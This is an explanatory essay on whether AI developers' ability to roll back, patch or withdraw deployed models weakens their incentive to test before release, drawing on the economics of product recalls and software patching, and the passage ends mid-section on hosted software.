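# Why spending on fixing deployed AI failures may crowd out spending on preventing them

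## What it means for repair to crowd out prevention

AI developers can deal with a model's faults before or after release. Before release, they can test the model, train it more safely, or hold it back. After release, they can withdraw it, patch it, limit who uses it, or warn people. Both kinds of work take money and staff time, and a developer that expects to repair a model quickly has less reason to spend heavily on preventing faults. Whether developers behave this way is an open question, and it matters most when a fault causes harm before it can be repaired.

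A small case shows the problem. In January 2026 Google removed its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of search results, from two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests. The Guardian had found that the summaries gave many figures with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might have mistaken a bad result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor. Google disputed part of this, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports the company as saying its clinicians had found that the information "was not inaccurate" in many instances. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, the Guardian could at first still bring up summaries by rewording the search, but checks some hours after it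 published found none.

As far as a user could tell, Google's repair was to switch a feature off for certain searches, which is cheap. We can't tell from the removal whether having such an easy fix led Google to check its health summaries less thoroughly before showing them to the public. Google might have tested them just as much without an off switch.

### Prevention, remedy and crowding out

Prevention is spending before release that lowers the chance or severity of a failure. It includes testing, safer training, and delaying release, which counts as spending because the developer gives up revenue while it waits. A remedy is any action after release that limits the harm from a failure. Examples include a rollback, which replaces a faulty version with an earlier one; a hotfix, which is a quick, narrow change to a running system; and a warning to users. Makers of physical goods also use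 recalls, in which they repair, replace or take back products already sold.

Repair crowds out prevention when the availability of remedies, or spending on them, reduces prevention. Availability alone is enough, because a developer that expects to be able to repair failures may cut its testing long before any occur.

Before releasing a new version of an AI system, a developer may pay to keep an older one ready to run in case the new one fails. This spending counts as repair, even though the developer pays before any failure, because it has no effect until something goes wrong.

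### What a developer can change after release

A chatbot's behaviour comes from several layers, and each takes a different amount of work to repair. The deepest layer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Changing them means more training and then more testing, because training that removes one fault can introduce another. The next layer is standing instructions, text that the provider places ahead of every user's message and that an employee can edit in minutes. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. The last layer is access, which covers who has an account, how much they may use it, and which features they get.

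Instructions, filters and access rules do not change a model's weights, so the tendency that caused the failure remains and may reappear when a user finds a phrasing that the fix does not cover.

How much of this a developer controls depends on where the model runs. When a model runs on its provider's computers, the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. Mythos 5 returned first to some "trusted" American organisations, and the government lifted its controls less than three weeks after the order, according to Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos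 AI models* (2026). By then Anthropic had added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes. The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a model from every customer, but it is weak evidence of how readily a company would do so on its own initiative, because a government order prompted it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, keep and alter. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

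### The remedies O'Brien, Ee and Williams listed

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and dated September 2023, is a detailed catalogue of these tools for advanced AI. O'Brien, Ee and Williams found very little public work on what to do once a dangerous model was already in use, so they borrowed procedures from computer security, where teams rehearse their response to break-ins. They drew heavily on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues for the tools, which they sorted into five groups. That paper has an appendix on safety controls for deployed models.

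| Group | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can take in at once, resets sessions, restricts customers' own retraining or the model's freedom to act alone, or tries to train a dangerous ability away |
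| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Removes the model from the market, cuts power to its machines, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for approved customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The catalogue includes rollback only as a fallback for customers who cannot do without a service, not in a row of its own.

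O'Brien and colleagues made four recommendations. Developers should keep control over access to their models, including when a partner company holds the weights. They should set up dedicated teams with written response plans and thresholds for action. They should use contracts to warn customers that restrictions may come, and to require backup systems where an outage could hurt people. Companies and regulators should work out a common approach, so that when one firm discovers a danger, the others learn of it.

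They also expected developers to use these tools too little, and worried that companies would hesitate more to withdraw a model once other people's software depended on it. Pulling a model breaks the products that customers have built on it, which reduces the developer's revenue, damages its reputation and may bring legal trouble if its contracts are careless. Customers may also leave for a competitor that keeps its model available. Early withdrawals were easier. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

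This reluctance to shut a model down bears on crowding out in two ways. First, a shutdown that loses customers is expensive, so having that option gives a developer little excuse to skimp on testing. Cheap tools, such as filters and edited instructions, are more likely to weaken prevention. Second, and worse, a developer may test less because it could always shut the model down, then be unwilling to do so when the model fails.

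Much of what the paper proposed has since become common practice. METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared components include safeguards on deployed models and conditions for halting deployment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that European law requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), four vendors offer at least part of a documented set of procedures for slowing access, suspending customers, retiring versions and shutting down.

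The tools for responding to failures in deployed AI have developed faster than the rules for when to use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for listing market removal as a last resort without specifying exactly what would trigger it. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still called for standard playbooks on when to revoke access or roll back a model.

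### Three routes to crowding out

**A cheap remedy lowers the return on prevention.** Let x be what a developer spends on prevention, p(x) the chance of a failure, and K what one failure costs the developer, repairs included. To minimize x + p(x)·K, the developer spends until the last dollar of prevention saves one dollar of expected failure costs (−p′(x)·K = 1). A good remedy lowers K, so if prevention has diminishing returns, the developer spends less on it. Economists have worked out this result more fully for product recalls.

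Suppose a round of tests costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a failure from 10% to 4%. If a failure costs the developer $50 million, the tests save $3 million on average and are worth buying. If the developer can use a rollback to limit the cost of a failure to $20 million, the same tests save only $1.2 million on average. That is less than the tests cost, so a developer that weighs only its own costs will skip them.

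Skipping the tests may be sensible. The developer's expected bill has fallen from $4 million to $2 million, and if $20 million covers all the harm, nobody is worse off. But suppose each failure also does $30 million of harm to users that the developer never pays for. Counting that harm, the tests save $3 million again, and skipping them leaves everyone except the developer worse off.

O'Brien and colleagues raised a similar worry. They wrote that competition may push companies to play down risks before release, "placing undue reliance on deployment corrections". They called the size of the effect unclear, citing companies that had delayed models for safety tests as well as companies that had rushed. In their argument, competition reduces prevention and companies then rely on remedies, whereas crowding out requires the remedies themselves to help cause the reduction.

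**Repair uses the same people and computing power as prevention.** This kind of crowding out begins only after a failure. The response team that O'Brien and colleagues describe includes AI developers alongside security staff, lawyers and communications people. Those developers may well be the ones who would otherwise be testing the next model. Retraining a faulty model and checking the result also uses chips that could have run those tests. More money helps only slowly, since a company cannot hire and train specialists in the week of an incident. The dedicated response team that the paper recommends would probably keep routine incidents from interrupting the testers, but a serious failure would still require whoever understands the model best.

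**A quick fix hides evidence that prevention was needed.** Removing a summary from two searches stops complaints about those two searches. If the cause lies in how the system handles medical reference ranges in general, those complaints would have helped reveal it. Managers instead see a fault that was easy to fix and conclude that their testing was adequate. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted for criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that a response team preserve evidence before anyone settles on a preferred explanation.

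Outsiders have even less information. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract and classify the reported responses. Restrictions or withdrawals appeared in roughly 20% to 25% of the classified records, and investigations of the incident in 30% to 43%. The articles show what organisations announced, which may differ from what they did. Companies mostly keep retraining, internal testing and changes to monitoring private, as the authors point out, so these figures cannot show whether a withdrawal led to better testing or replaced it.

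### Telling crowding out from a large repair budget

A company can spend heavily on repair without crowding out prevention. It may have more users than last year, or a more capable model that needs more of both. Suppose its prevention budget rises from $10 million to $12 million while its repair budget rises from $5 million to $30 million. Prevention's share of the total falls from 67% to 29%, even though the company spends more on it than before.

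Repair crowds out prevention if a developer would have done more prevention without the ability to repair. If the company in the example spent $12 million on prevention but would have spent $15 million had it been unable to repair its models after release, then repair crowded out $3 million of prevention, even though the budget grew. If it would have spent $12 million anyway, there was no crowding out. Prevention also includes delaying release, so if a developer with no means of repair would have held its model back for three months, those months count as lost prevention.

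Nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without the remedy, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can look at what happened to testing when repair suddenly became cheaper, or compare similar firms that differ in how easily they can repair failures. But repair often gets cheaper at the same time as the product changes, and firms that can repair easily tend to differ in other ways. Internal records of who moved from testing to incident work, and what they left unfinished, would be better evidence.

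Repair and prevention can also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Failures in use teach developers what to test for, and some dangers appear only after release, when users connect a model to new tools or find ways to make it act for longer on its own. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long safe period, which allows a kind of automated agent to work that had kept stalling under the old limit. Tests under the old limit would not have revealed this. Repair in such a case takes nothing away from prevention, and developers can include the new use in the next round of tests.

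That requires someone to learn from each incident. The paper recommends a review after each one to find the root cause, work out why earlier checks missed it, and change those checks. The review takes days or weeks of work by people who understand the model, and a company that has just fixed its problem with a filter may see little reason to spare them.

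## Product recalls and the incentive to build safely

Economists have studied the choice between prevention and repair most closely for ordinary manufactured goods. Recalls of these goods are common. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, reports that recalls in 2002 covered almost 19 million cars, about one in eleven on American roads. In 2003, recalls of other consumer products covered roughly 60 million purchases.

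Recalls vary widely in how well they work. In the summer of 2000 the kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma heard from two customers who could not turn off the gas on a small propane grill. Nobody had been hurt. The company traced nearly 1,000 buyers, mostly through credit card records, and offered each the $200 purchase price plus a $50 gift certificate. All but two grills came back. In 1987 BernzOMatic recalled a cheap gas heater after carbon monoxide from it had killed almost forty people. The company offered $250 for a heater that had cost $35, yet by one estimate more than 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters stayed in people's homes.

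A maker that expects to get nearly every faulty unit back has less reason to pay for a safer design. Spier's paper works out how much less, and whether the reduction is a problem.

### Buying back a dangerous product

In Spier's model, a maker sells one unit to each buyer. The maker learns how dangerous the product is only after the sale, when buyers also learn how much they value it. Someone who heats a home with a gas heater all winter may reasonably accept a risk that someone who uses it twice a year should not. So when the maker discovers a serious danger, the best outcome is usually for some buyers to stop using the product and others to continue. Because contacting past buyers has a fixed cost, a warning is worth sending only when the danger passes some threshold.

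Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless. Buyers who expect full compensation for any injury have no reason of their own to stop using the product, so the maker has to pay them to stop. (Full compensation is easier to imagine for a scorched kitchen than for a death, but the model assumes it for all harm.) The maker offers a buyback price b, and everyone who values the product at less than b sends it back. If h is the expected harm per unit and G(b) is the share of buyers who accept, the maker's cost per unit sold is

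b·G(b) + h·(1 − G(b)) + the cost of contacting buyers.

Raising the offer b by a dollar brings in a few more units, each of which saves the maker h − b, but it also adds a dollar to the payment for every unit that would have come back anyway. The maker's best offer balances these two effects, so that (h − b)·g(b) = G(b), where g(b) measures how many buyers are on the verge of accepting. The best offer is therefore always below h.

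Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $20 and $120, the expected harm turns out to be $60 a unit, and contacting buyers costs $2 a unit. The maker does best by offering $40, which a fifth of buyers accept. But two-fifths should stop using the product, because they value it at less than the $60 of expected harm.

The maker also offers too few buybacks because it ignores what buyers gain from them. Before contact costs, the $40 offer saves the maker $4 per unit sold. It is worth another $2 per unit sold to buyers, some of whom get $40 for something they valued at $25. With these numbers, a warning is worth its cost once the expected harm exceeds $40 a unit, but the maker offers a buyback only once the expected harm exceeds about $48.

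### Less prevention and higher welfare

Spier compared strict liability with two other rules. Under the first, no liability, buyers bear their own losses, and the maker never warns them or buys anything back because it would gain nothing. The second, a post-sale duty to warn, is a kind of negligence rule, so the maker pays for injuries only if it failed to take reasonable care. Here that means it kept quiet about a danger serious enough to justify the cost of a warning. Warned buyers bear their own losses, so they stop using the product when the risk outweighs its value to them.

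Spier then let the maker in the model spend money before the sale to lower the chance that the product is dangerous. The maker spends the most on prevention with no liability, less under strict liability, and the least under the duty to warn. Welfare, the total benefit to buyers and maker after all costs, is highest under the duty to warn and lowest with no liability.

In Spier's model, a maker with no liability spends the most on safety because buyers can see how safe the design is before they pay. They know that nobody will warn them later, so they will pay a large premium for a safe product, and the maker invests in safety to earn it. Buyers who can count on a warning will pay a smaller premium for the same safety. Under strict liability, buyers will even pay slightly more for a riskier product, since they expect compensation for any injury and might also sell the product back for more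 than it is worth to them. The maker still invests in safety because a riskier product raises its own costs by more than the extra amount buyers will pay.

All three cases fit the earlier condition for prevention spending, with the cost of a failure, K, replaced by H − B. Here H is the average harm if the product is dangerous, and B is the average value of the later remedy after its costs. The maker spends until

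−p′(x)·(H − B) = 1.

B is zero with no liability, positive under strict liability, and largest under the duty to warn.

In the example above, suppose a safety measure costs $5.50 a unit and cuts the chance of the $60 danger from 20% to 10%.

| Rule | Loss per unit if the product is dangerous, after any remedy | What the measure saves on average | Does the maker buy it? | Total expected cost per unit |
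|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $60 | $6.00 | Yes | $11.50 |
| Strict liability | $56 | $5.60 | Yes | $11.10 |
| Duty to warn | $54 | $5.40 | No | $10.80 |

If the measure cost $5.80, the maker would buy it only with no liability.

The duty to warn costs the least because it gets the right people to stop using a dangerous product. Once they stop, the $5.50 preventive measure saves only $5.40, less than it costs. If the maker skips it, a remedy has crowded out prevention and everyone is better off. A fall in prevention is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that something has gone wrong.

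This conclusion assumes that a court enforcing the duty to warn would know how dangerous the product was, how much buyers valued it and what a warning would have cost. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions" and suggests strict liability as a workable second best, because a court then needs to observe only the harm.

The assumption that buyers can see safety spending matters more for AI. Buyers will not pay extra for safety spending they cannot see. Under the duty to warn, a dangerous product would then cost the maker only the $2 it spends contacting people. Halving the chance of danger would save the maker 20 cents, so it would refuse a $1 measure that saved the maker and buyers a combined $5.40. Strict liability does better here because the maker pays for buybacks and injuries. Spier reaches the same view without a full formal analysis, and suggests adding compulsory testing like that required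 of car and drug makers, or a negligence rule for the original design.

An AI developer's customers are usually closer to this second case. They can try a model out, but they have little way of knowing how hard the developer looked for rare failures.

### When liability also raises sales

Spier's model assumes that every consumer buys one unit under every rule, so sales are fixed. *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2012) lets sales change, which makes the link between liability and prevention more complicated.

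In Chen and Hua's model, making a firm pay for more of the harm its product does has two opposing effects on its incentive to prevent faults. The first, which they call the substitution effect, is that the firm has more reason to recall or repair a bad product, and those remedies reduce the value of preventing the fault. The second, the output effect, is that greater liability makes the product more attractive to buyers, so the firm sells more of it. Work on the design then protects more units, which raises the return on prevention.

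Together the two effects can produce an inverted U, with prevention first rising and then falling as liability grows. In an invented example, a firm at low liability sells 1,000 units and rarely provides a remedy, so a failure costs the firm and its buyers $100 a unit. Cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point is therefore worth $1,000. At moderate liability, the firm sells 1,200 units, and a few remedies reduce the loss to $90 a unit, so the same cut is worth $1,080. At full liability, it sells 1,300 units but repairs them so thoroughly that the loss is only $50 a unit. The cut is then worth $650, and the firm spends less on prevention than it did at low liability.

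The peak may not be best for society, because the remedies that displace prevention also do good. In an earlier version of the work, *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2010) found that full liability tends to be best when a bad product could cause consumers large losses, but partial liability can be better when the possible loss is smaller. They also found that the firm always prefers full liability, while consumers may be better off with less.

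Because of the inverted U, a regulator that raises liability could lead a firm to test less or more, depending on how much sales respond and how good the remedies are. Chen and Hua's result is theoretical and does not show where any real industry falls on the curve.

### Harm to people outside the sale

In Spier's model, the product injures only its buyers, and the price they pay reflects that risk. But a car can also hit a pedestrian, who had no part in the sale. As with the earlier $2 million round of tests, harm to people outside the sale can make it wrong to skip prevention.

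Suppose a failure would cost a firm $100 million, and the firm can spend $8 million on prevention to cut the chance of failure from 20% to 10%. Prevention saves $10 million on average, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the firm acquires a remedy that costs $5 million to use and averts $70 million of the harm. A failure then costs the firm $35 million, and prevention saves only $3.5 million on average, so the firm stops buying it.

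Suppose each failure also does $60 million of harm to outsiders, which the firm ignores and the remedy does not reduce. Prevention would then cost $8 million and save society $9.5 million, so the firm would be wrong to skip it.

Whether the remedy itself has left society worse off is a separate question that depends on the size of the outside harm. The table gives the expected cost to everyone, including prevention, in millions of dollars.

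| Harm to outsiders per failure | Prevention, no remedy | Remedy, no prevention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 7 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 24 | 19 | 17.5 |
| 150 | 33 | 37 | 26.5 |

The firm chooses the first column of costs without the remedy and the second with it. If outsiders bear $60 million, the remedy lowers the total from $24 million to $19 million, although combining it with prevention would lower the total further. If they bear $150 million, the remedy raises the total from $33 million to $37 million. With these numbers, prevention is worth its cost to society once the outside harm exceeds $45 million, and the remedy makes society worse off once the harm exceeds $110 million.

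The remedy in this example does nothing for outsiders. One that protected them as well as it protects customers would give a much better result. The result therefore depends heavily on whose harm a remedy reduces and how soon, because a remedy that arrives after the damage has spread will mostly save the firm's own future costs.

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) later modeled AI products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can injure third parties and may also carry a small risk of harm so large that no company could pay for it. They found that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop them from giving the AI too much autonomy. This higher liability can raise welfare even when it reduces research and development. But when research aims specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule in their model leads to the best levels of both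 autonomy and research.

### What a recall costs the maker

The $5 million remedy in the example is cheap. Real recalls may cost a company much more than the repair bill, because buyers and investors learn from them that its products are faulty.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, measured how car and drug companies' share prices moved when the companies announced recalls. Shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, cites their study for a loss of twelve times the direct cost. Spier notes that rival companies' shares fell too, which suggests that buyers had become warier of the whole industry.

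A multiple that large would change the answer in the worked example. If using the remedy cost the firm $60 million instead of $5 million, it would still be worth using, since it averts $70 million of harm. But a failure would then cost the firm $90 million, so prevention would save $9 million, and the firm would again spend $8 million on it.

Later research casts doubt on the multiple, at least for cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) published a critique of the original study. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, found that share prices regained most of their losses about a week after car recalls. Lasting losses occurred mainly in 1977 and 1978, when the government was enforcing the rules vigorously, and at Chrysler, which was already vulnerable. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, examined 201 American car recalls between 1980 and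 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on share prices in the days around the announcement.

Share prices are also an awkward measure of what a remedy costs, because investors learn about the defect and the repair on the same day, when the company announces the recall. Some of the fall in price reflects the defect, and the company might have suffered that part anyway once injuries came to light. Better evidence is needed to show that recalls are so costly that they don't weaken companies' incentive to prevent defects, and the car studies as a group don't provide it.

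Jovanovic accepts the large multiple and still concludes that makers put too little effort into quality. In his model, buyers cannot see a company's effort on quality, so they judge it by how long the company has gone without a defect. Each defect lowers the price the company can charge, and its reputation then recovers until the next one. He fits the model to recalls by transport equipment makers between 1978 and 2007 and estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a company's value. That is too little to make companies take enough care, and welfare reaches only 26% of the best attainable level.

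He proposes a heavy tax on recalls and a subsidy for production. This works in his model because every defect becomes public and the law requires the company to compensate its customers. If only the maker knows about the danger, as in Spier's model, a tax on recalls would give it a good reason to keep quiet, much as liability does when a recall can lead to lawsuits.

### Who starts recalls, and how many products get fixed

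According to Spier, car companies start about 80% of American car recalls and the government starts the rest. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest car makers from 1980 to 1998 and found that cheap recalls were more likely to come from the manufacturer. The government tended to start larger recalls that involved less hazardous defects, older models and companies in weak financial condition.

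This is roughly what Spier's model predicts, since a manufacturer in the model acts only when it will save more than it spends. It also means that the high share of voluntary recalls is a poor guide to how companies behave when a remedy is expensive. A 1983 *Wall Street Journal* report described General Motors trying to avoid a recall by persuading the government that it was not dangerous for a car's rear wheel and axle to fall off.

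Many owners of recalled products never bring them in. Spier cites a 2004 estimate that a third of recalled vehicles go unrepaired, and says the share is far higher for toys, appliances, electronics and child car seats. GAO's *Auto Safety* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office, also found that many recalled vehicles are never fixed. Rupp and Taylor found that owners are most likely to respond when the defect is hazardous and makes the news.

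A remedy averts less harm when fewer customers take it up, which should in principle give the firm more reason to prevent faults. In the worked example, if the remedy reaches only two-thirds of the products and averts harm in proportion, a failure costs the firm about $58 million. Prevention then saves $5.8 million, still less than the $8 million it costs. Take-up would have to fall below about 36% before the firm would pay for prevention again. This assumes that the firm pays for injuries from unrepaired products. If it does not, low take-up hurts customers without giving the firm any more reason to build safely.

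When an AI model runs on its provider's own computers, the provider can fix it centrally, which is cheaper and more complete than any car recall. The provider's incentive to cut spending on prevention should therefore be stronger than a carmaker's, provided that the change removes the fault.

### Reliability after a recall

A company can also learn from a recall and build better products. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert looked for this effect between 1995 and 2011 in 27 car brands that together made up about 95% of American passenger car sales.

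The study measured the size of each brand's recalls relative to its sales the year before. It compared this with the number of problems that owners of new cars reported one year later, and with injuries from vehicle faults and the number of recalls two years later. When a brand's recalls grew, its later cars had fewer problems, and injuries and the number of recalls fell. The owner reports covered all of a brand's new models, including those outside the recall, so the improvement went beyond repairing the original fault.

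However, the effects look small. In the units of the paper's summary statistics, an increase in recalled vehicles equal to a full year's sales is associated with about 0.9 fewer injuries per million vehicles sold, compared with an average of about 70. The number of later recalls falls by less than 0.1 a year, compared with an average of about seven. Some of the improvement may have happened without any recall, because a brand is likely to do better after an unusually bad year.

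The improvement was greater for companies whose models shared more factories and parts, probably because a lesson from one model applied to the others. It was weaker for brands the public already rated highly. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good brand's recall as a fluke, which leaves the company under less pressure to change.

They also argue that companies learn more from large recalls because small ones are easy to dismiss as aberrations. This is discouraging for AI because so many fixes are small. Editing an instruction or blocking a few searches is far less of a shock to a developer than recalling a year's worth of cars is to a carmaker.

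In Jovanovic's model, by contrast, a company that has just recalled a defective product has little reputation left to lose, so it makes the least effort then and more as its record recovers. He notes a similar pattern among eBay sellers, who tend to receive their second negative feedback after a shorter wait than their first. The two results differ on whether a public failure makes a company more careful, but they don't directly contradict each other, because Kalaignanam and colleagues compare larger recalls with smaller ones, while Jovanovic's model follows the time since the last recall.

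Neither study can show how much prevention car companies would do if recalls were impossible. Every company in the data knew when it designed its cars that it could recall them. A company might build less carefully for that reason, then improve somewhat after each recall. The car study would detect the improvement but not the initial reduction in care.

Recalls also take up staff time. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) studied American medical device companies in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's summary, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, reports that a single recall slows a company's development of new products by up to 43 days, at a cost of more than $10 million in revenue. Competitors' product development speeds up. The delay is consistent with repair drawing on the same people as other work, but it doesn't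 show that safety work suffered. Engineers may have stopped working on new devices to deal with the recall, or they may have spent the extra weeks checking those devices for the same fault, which would be prevention.

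## Software patches and the choice to release early

A carmaker pays mechanics to repair recalled cars one at a time, so recalling twice as many cars costs roughly twice as much. A software company corrects a fault in a program people already use by writing a piece of code called a patch. Copying the patch to every user costs almost nothing, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows.

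Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modeled a company's choice between releasing a buggy program early and fixing it later, or testing for longer and releasing a cleaner one. They concluded that the fixed cost of patching gives a vendor a reason to release a buggier program early and patch it later, when the market is larger.

### A repair the vendor pays for once

A simplified version of the model shows the trade-off. Suppose a vendor tests its program for t months, after which B(t) bugs remain. Each month of delay loses w dollars of revenue per user, and each bug takes d dollars off what a user will pay if nobody ever fixes it. After release, the vendor can spend F(s) on patches that avert a share s of the harm from the remaining bugs. With N users, its total cost is

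N·[w·t + d·B(t)·(1 − s)] + F(s).

The vendor writes each patch only once, so F(s) is not multiplied by N. It improves its patches until the last dollar spent on them saves one dollar of bug costs across all users, which happens when F′(s) = N·d·B(t). A vendor with more users therefore patches more.

It also tests until another month would lose as much revenue as it saves in bug costs:

−B′(t)·d·(1 − s) = w.

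The ability to patch software after release reduces the benefit of testing it beforehand. If patches will avert a share s of the harm from any bug, removing the bug before release prevents only the remaining share, 1 − s. If patches will avert 80% of the harm, a month of testing has to remove five times as many bugs to be worth the delay as it would without patches.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs today and would have 40 after three more months of testing. Each month of delay costs $1.50 per user, and each unfixed bug costs 10 cents per user. For $650,000, the vendor can write patches that avert 80% of the harm. The table shows each plan's cost per user.

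| Plan | 80,000 users | 200,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, never patch | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Release now, then patch | $10.13 | $5.25 |
| Test for three months, never patch | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| Test for three months, then patch | $13.43 | $8.55 |

With 80,000 users, the vendor does best to test the program for three months and never patch it. The best choice switches at 100,000 users, so with 200,000 the vendor does best to release the program today with all 100 bugs and patch it afterwards.

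Unlike with software, the number of buyers does not affect how long the maker of a physical product tests it. If every unit cost $8 to repair, the maker would test for three months whether it sold 80,000 units or 200,000. In Arora and colleagues' model, too, market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. When costs are comparable, the model predicts that a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods but spends more on fixing it later.

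### Why a monopolist may release too late

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

The reason is that a monopolist charges a high price and so sells too few copies. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so society does best when everyone who has any use for the program gets one. In the example above, suppose 200,000 people would use the program if it were nearly free, but only 80,000 buy it at the monopolist's price. With 80,000 customers, patches are too expensive per user, so the monopolist tests for three months. If all 200,000 had the program, and lost as much from delay and bugs as the paying customers do, the best plan would be to release it immediately and patch it.

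So a vendor can test more than is ideal, and a cheaper patch would then be an improvement if it led the vendor to release sooner. But this result depends on the benchmark used to judge the monopolist. In *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) held the set of buyers fixed and found that, in their main model, the vendor spends too little on security for those buyers.

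A vendor that charges everyone the same price can charge only what its least keen buyer will pay. In their model, the least keen buyers also lose the least in an attack. Suppose 1,000 people buy a program, and a security flaw would cost them $30 each on average but would cost the least keen buyer only $10. Removing the flaw before release is worth $30,000 to the buyers as a group, but it lets the vendor raise its price by only $10 and earn $10,000 more. If removing the flaw costs $20,000, the vendor therefore leaves it in.

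Unpatched machines add to the problem because hackers in the model put more effort into an attack when more machines are exposed. Choi and colleagues note that a vendor could overspend on security under other assumptions, such as if a program had so many flaws that the people with the most use for it avoided it.

The two results are compatible because a monopolist may test too little for its own customers and still test more than a vendor would if everyone had the program. For studying crowding out, the comparison with a fixed set of buyers is usually more useful because it concerns the people a fault would actually harm.

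### Competition and the release date

The working paper behind the model, *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), also covered a market with two competing firms. The firm whose product is worth more to customers always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and the firm spends more on patching it.

The working paper describes patching and early entry as complements, meaning that a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. A good repair team therefore helps make an early release profitable, and having one is weak evidence of how carefully the firm tested.

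A monopolist releases too late, so users benefit when competition moves the release somewhat earlier. The earlier release stops being good if it comes before the date that is best for users, or if the bugs also hurt people who never chose the product.

### Letting users find the faults

Releasing early also saves a vendor some of the cost of looking for bugs, because its users find them. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modeled programs that automatically send a report to the vendor when they crash. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million such reports a day by 2010. Microsoft said error reports helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP by the second major update.

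In August and Niculescu's model, testers and users find bugs at a rate proportional to the number still hidden. Before release, the vendor's own testers search for them. After release, users take over, and the search speeds up as their number grows. For instance, a vendor's testers might find 10% of the hidden bugs each month. If each user who sends reports finds only one in a million of the hidden bugs each month, 200,000 such users together find 20%.

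Users also find bugs that testers can't, because some failures arise only from the particular mix of hardware and programs on a customer's machine.

August and Niculescu found that better error reporting may make it worthwhile for a vendor to delay release, because reports cost money to process. When that cost is large compared with the damage bugs do to the vendor's reputation, vendors with less disciplined development release later if each part of the program generates more reports. These vendors have more bugs to begin with. August and Niculescu cite figures showing that organisations with the least mature development methods averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with about one for the most mature.

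Some vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. In 2004 Mozilla began offering $500 for each critical flaw. Choi and colleagues found that a bounty can benefit every user, but they warned that it may also affect how much vendors invest before release. Their equations imply that vendors invest less, at least when the set of buyers stays the same.

Suppose a million people use a program and 300,000 of them never install patches. If hackers find a flaw first, all million are exposed. If the vendor finds it first and issues a patch, hackers can discover the flaw by studying the patch, but only the 300,000 are exposed. Say the vendor has a 40% chance of finding a flaw first, and when it doesn't, hackers have a 50% chance of finding it. Each flaw then exposes 420,000 users on average. If a bounty for reporting flaws raises the vendor's chance to 60%, the average falls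 to 380,000. The users are safer, but the vendor gains about a tenth less from removing a flaw before release.

### When the vendor runs the software

Customers install traditional software on their own machines and bear much of the cost when it fails. With hosted software, also called software as a service, the vendor runs the program on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. The vendor then bears more of the cost of defects, so we might expect it to test more carefully.

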